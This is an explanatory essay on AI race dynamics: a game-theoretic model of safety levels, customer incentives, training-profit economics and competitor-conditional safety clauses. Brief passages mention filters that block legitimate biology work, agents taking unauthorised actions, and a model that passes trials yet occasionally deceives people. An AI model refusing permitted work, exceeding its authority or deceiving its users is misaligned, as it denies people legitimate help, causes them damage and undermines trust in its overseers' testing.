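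A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, which is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, and e is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.1, and B can beat it with a safety level just under 0.5. B's expected payoff from winning is then about 0.5, compared with 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5) from letting A win, so B races. If A lowers its safety level to 0.6, B would need a safety level below 0.3 to win. B's expected payoff from winning would then be just under 0.3, while letting A win gives B 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so B no longer gains by racing. A therefore wins with a 40% chance of disaster.

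In general, the leader's safety level is

s = (leader's capability − runner-up's capability) / e

up to a maximum of 1. If B catches up to 0.85, A's lead falls to 0.05 and its safety level to 0.1, so the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 90%. Convergence is dangerous in this game because the leader pays for its precautions out of its lead. Lower enmity has the opposite effect. If e were 0.05, A could take every precaution even with the smaller lead.

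The chance of disaster depends on the number of teams (n), what they know and how much skill matters (μ). When μ is 1, the largest possible difference in skill counts as much as dropping every precaution, and when μ is 4, it counts four times as much. If teams don't know even their own capability, each chooses s = μ / (n × e). If each team knows only its own capability (c), it chooses s = c / (1 + e × (n − 1)). The table gives the average chance of disaster when e is 0.5.

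| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Races are much safer when skill matters more, since a weak team then gains little by taking risks. More teams usually make races more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety to give up. But when μ, which sets how much skill matters, is 1, teams do better knowing everyone's capability than only their own, because a leader that can see it is far ahead can take more care.

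Frontier developers are closest to the bottom row, because they can learn a lot about who is ahead from public tests and each other's products. They also resemble the small-lead example, because the top position changes every few weeks. The game is too simple to give a realistic probability of disaster, but it helps explain why a developer might want to be careful and still doubt that it can be without falling behind.

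### What repeat customers change

The racing game has one round, and the winner takes everything. But AI developers sell to the same customers month after month, so they can lose future business if a release goes wrong.

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month and could earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model a month early. Releasing early adds a 5% chance of an incident that would drive away a fifth of its customers for a year. Such an incident would cost $2.4 billion in revenue, so the expected loss is $120 million, less than the gain, and the developer goes ahead. If the chance were 10%, the expected loss would be $240 million and the developer would wait.

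Falling behind in one round of releases also matters less when the next is coming soon. OpenAI could shelve a model in September partly because it could expect to have another ready within months, and its customers were unlikely to leave before then.

But the developer's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If the same incident cost outsiders $10 billion, a 5% chance of it would be $500 million in expected harm, which the developer would ignore unless a court or regulator made it pay. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in November that AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control, which could make them pay for some of that harm.

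The prospect of repeat business also restrains developers less if they believe one round of competition will decide everything. A model that could rapidly improve its successors might give its owner a lead that nobody could close. The departing Anthropic researcher wrote that his former colleagues understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", Fortune (2026) reported. They reasoned that no rival would be as responsible. If every developer believes it is the most responsible, each has a reason to hurry that the prospect of future business can't offset. A company might therefore be careful with an ordinary product and still race towards self-improving AI.

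### Which kinds of safety buyers pay for

Anthropic originally hoped for a "race to the top", in which developers would compete to have better safeguards. This partly worked, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed its example. But those companies may have been responding to governments or their own staff, so their policies aren't good evidence that customers reward safety.

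The figure that best supports the idea is now two years old. In Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey, 46% of companies named security and safety as a reason for changing models. That category combines very different concerns. A hospital worried about leaked patient records would give the same answer as one worried about biological weapons, but the worry about leaks is far more likely to affect its choice of supplier.

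More recent events suggest that the two concerns can conflict. In 2026, Anthropic's rule that it would keep users' data for 30 days deterred some companies from using Claude Fable. Keeping data can help a developer detect someone who spreads a dangerous project over many harmless-looking requests, and that spring Anthropic had studied how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. If this was the reason for the rule, a measure meant to protect the public drove away customers who cared about security. The programs that block dangerous requests have a similar drawback, since they sometimes block legitimate work in biology.

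Buyers have a strong interest in whether an agent obeys them. Suppose a new model completes five more tasks in every 100 than the old one, and each completed task is worth $200. The buyer gains $1,000 per 100 tasks. If the new model also takes an unauthorised action once in every 1,000 tasks, and the damage from each action costs $20,000 to repair, the expected loss is $2,000 per 100 tasks, so the buyer should keep the old model. By this reasoning, customers would have punished OpenAI for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, provided they could trace the damage to the model.

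However, customers might not have noticed in time. A model that behaves well in a trial and only rarely deceives people could still win the contract. Customers depend on tests by developers and outside experts to find such faults, and no customer wants to pay for all that testing when its competitors would benefit equally.

Consumers sometimes reward principles more directly, as when Claude rose in the app rankings after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute was over how a government might use Claude, though, and few people can compare how well two companies protect their models from theft. Developers have also moved away from earlier positions without an obvious loss of customers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that companies that had once broadly banned military work were now seeking it.

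### Better models or cheaper tokens

Competition also affects what developers research. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, analyse how much a developer should spend on training if it wants the most profit. They assume that each customer needs a model of at least a certain quality, q, and will pay nothing for a worse one. The highest price at which the developer can sell any tokens is then

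highest price = ω × (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

where ω sets the scale of prices and γ (gamma) describes how quickly the benefits of better quality run out. If γ is −1, the price rises in a straight line with quality. If it is 0, the formula becomes ω × ln(q), and each doubling of quality adds the same amount. If it is well above 0, most customers already have a model that is good enough.

| Improvement in quality | Added to the highest price, γ = −1 | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
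|---|---|---|---|
| from 2 to 4 | 2 × ω | 0.69 × ω | 0.25 × ω |
| from 4 to 8 | 4 × ω | 0.69 × ω | 0.13 × ω |

Trivia questions probably resemble the last column. Long programming jobs and specialist research may be closer to the first, because better models can do work that no earlier model could.

To sell more tokens, the developer has to lower its price. Hao and Merrill show that at the best price,

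profit = (highest price − serving cost)² / (4 × δ) − training cost

where δ (delta) is how far the price must fall to sell one more unit. Suppose the highest price is $10 per million tokens, serving them costs $4, and each dollar off the price sells another quadrillion tokens. The developer should charge $7 and sell three quadrillion tokens, which earns it $9 billion before training costs.

A larger model might raise the highest price to $12 but cost $5 to serve. It would earn $12.25 billion, so the developer could spend up to $3.25 billion more on training it. A more efficient version of the old model might cost only $2 to serve. It would earn $16 billion at a price of $6, so the developer could spend up to $7 billion to achieve it. Taking a dollar off the serving cost is worth the same as adding a dollar to what buyers will pay. The efficient version earns more in this example because the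 larger model also costs more to run, as better models usually do.

Hao and Merrill tentatively conclude that training is growing faster than is profitable unless γ is about −0.77 or lower, meaning that extra quality loses little of its value. But they mistakenly compare a fivefold yearly rise in computing operations with a limit on the growth of spending in dollars, which is 4.1-fold when γ is 0. Hardware gives 1.37 times as many operations per dollar each year, so five times the operations cost only about 3.6 times as much. That is within the limit, so the figures don't show that developers are overspending.

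They also assume the developer has no competitors and leave competition to future work. To see what a rival changes, suppose two developers have equally good models, each worth $10 per million tokens to buyers and costing $4 to serve. If buyers see no other difference, both end up charging $4 and neither recovers its training costs. If one developer makes its model worth $12, it can charge just under $6 and take the whole market. If it sells a quadrillion tokens a month, it earns about $2 billion each month its lead lasts.

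Convergence makes even a small improvement valuable, because a developer without a lead earns nothing. But the developer can justify spending only $2 billion on that improvement if rivals catch up in a month, compared with $12 billion if they take six months. Close competition therefore encourages frequent, modest advances and discourages expensive ones that rivals can quickly match. It also rewards efficiency, because a developer that cut its serving cost to $2 per million tokens could undercut its rival and earn the same $2 per million tokens.

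Real developers keep more of the benefit than this example allows, because tastes differ and customers are slow to leave. Zhang and colleagues found that on OpenRouter, the extra revenue from a lead did not fade as the lead shrank, which makes a short lead worth much more than a month of higher prices. Convergence had also only slightly reduced how strongly a better model attracted users there.

Anthropic's spending is consistent with a strong incentive to keep improving its models. In the first half of 2026, it spent over $6.5 billion more on computing and infrastructure than its entire cost of revenue. At least that much therefore went to something other than serving paying customers, presumably mostly training and research. The difference was about 24 times what Anthropic spent on marketing and advertising.

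Competition favors research that improves the next release over research that only makes models safer for outsiders. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety goals can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, and it publishes those goals partly to make sure its teams give them resources. Some research serves both purposes, such as a method for detecting deception that can also make agents more reliable for customers, and competition should encourage this work. Protecting a model against government spies does much less for the next quarter's sales.

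### Clauses that follow rivals and rules that bind them

Anthropic's policy now makes some safeguards depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay for as long as it needs to contain catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it promises to match them or wait until it can. If one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to adopt it, but won't necessarily delay a release.

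The promise for a leading Anthropic works much like the formula in the racing game, where the leader uses its lead for safety, and it has the same weakness. If the leaders are as close together as they are today when they approach "highly capable" models, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no rival is near. "Highly capable" means that a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-class research teams. The second promise then no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Neither promise to delay therefore applies in a tight race with a reckless rival, which is the situation critics fear most.

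The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Such clauses make a policy more believable, because few people expect a company to let a reckless rival overtake it. But they also mean that if one company releases a dangerous model, a second can loosen its safeguards in response, and a third can cite both to do the same. Each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has a commercial reason to find them inadequate.

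A rule that binds everyone avoids this problem. In the earlier example, A has a capability of 0.9 and B has 0.85, and competition limits A to a safety level of 0.1. If a regulator requires both to choose at least 0.8, A still wins, and the chance of disaster falls from 90% to at most 20%. Neither team has to trust the other, because neither can gain by cutting safety below the minimum. A company can therefore oppose pausing alone and sincerely support a law that would slow everyone down. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own logic implies it should be pushing harder for such rules.

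Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that finds the standards too burdensome could leave. It also has no Chinese signatories, although Chinese developers are only a few months behind on many tasks. Its effect will depend on what the standards require, particularly whether an auditor can do more about a dangerous release than report it.

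Auditors could still make Anthropic's conditional promises more useful. Anthropic needs strong evidence of its competitors' safeguards to match them, but competitors have little reason to share that evidence with it directly. An auditor could examine each developer in confidence and publish whether it meets the standard. If every competitor met it, Anthropic would have to do the same or delay its most capable models.
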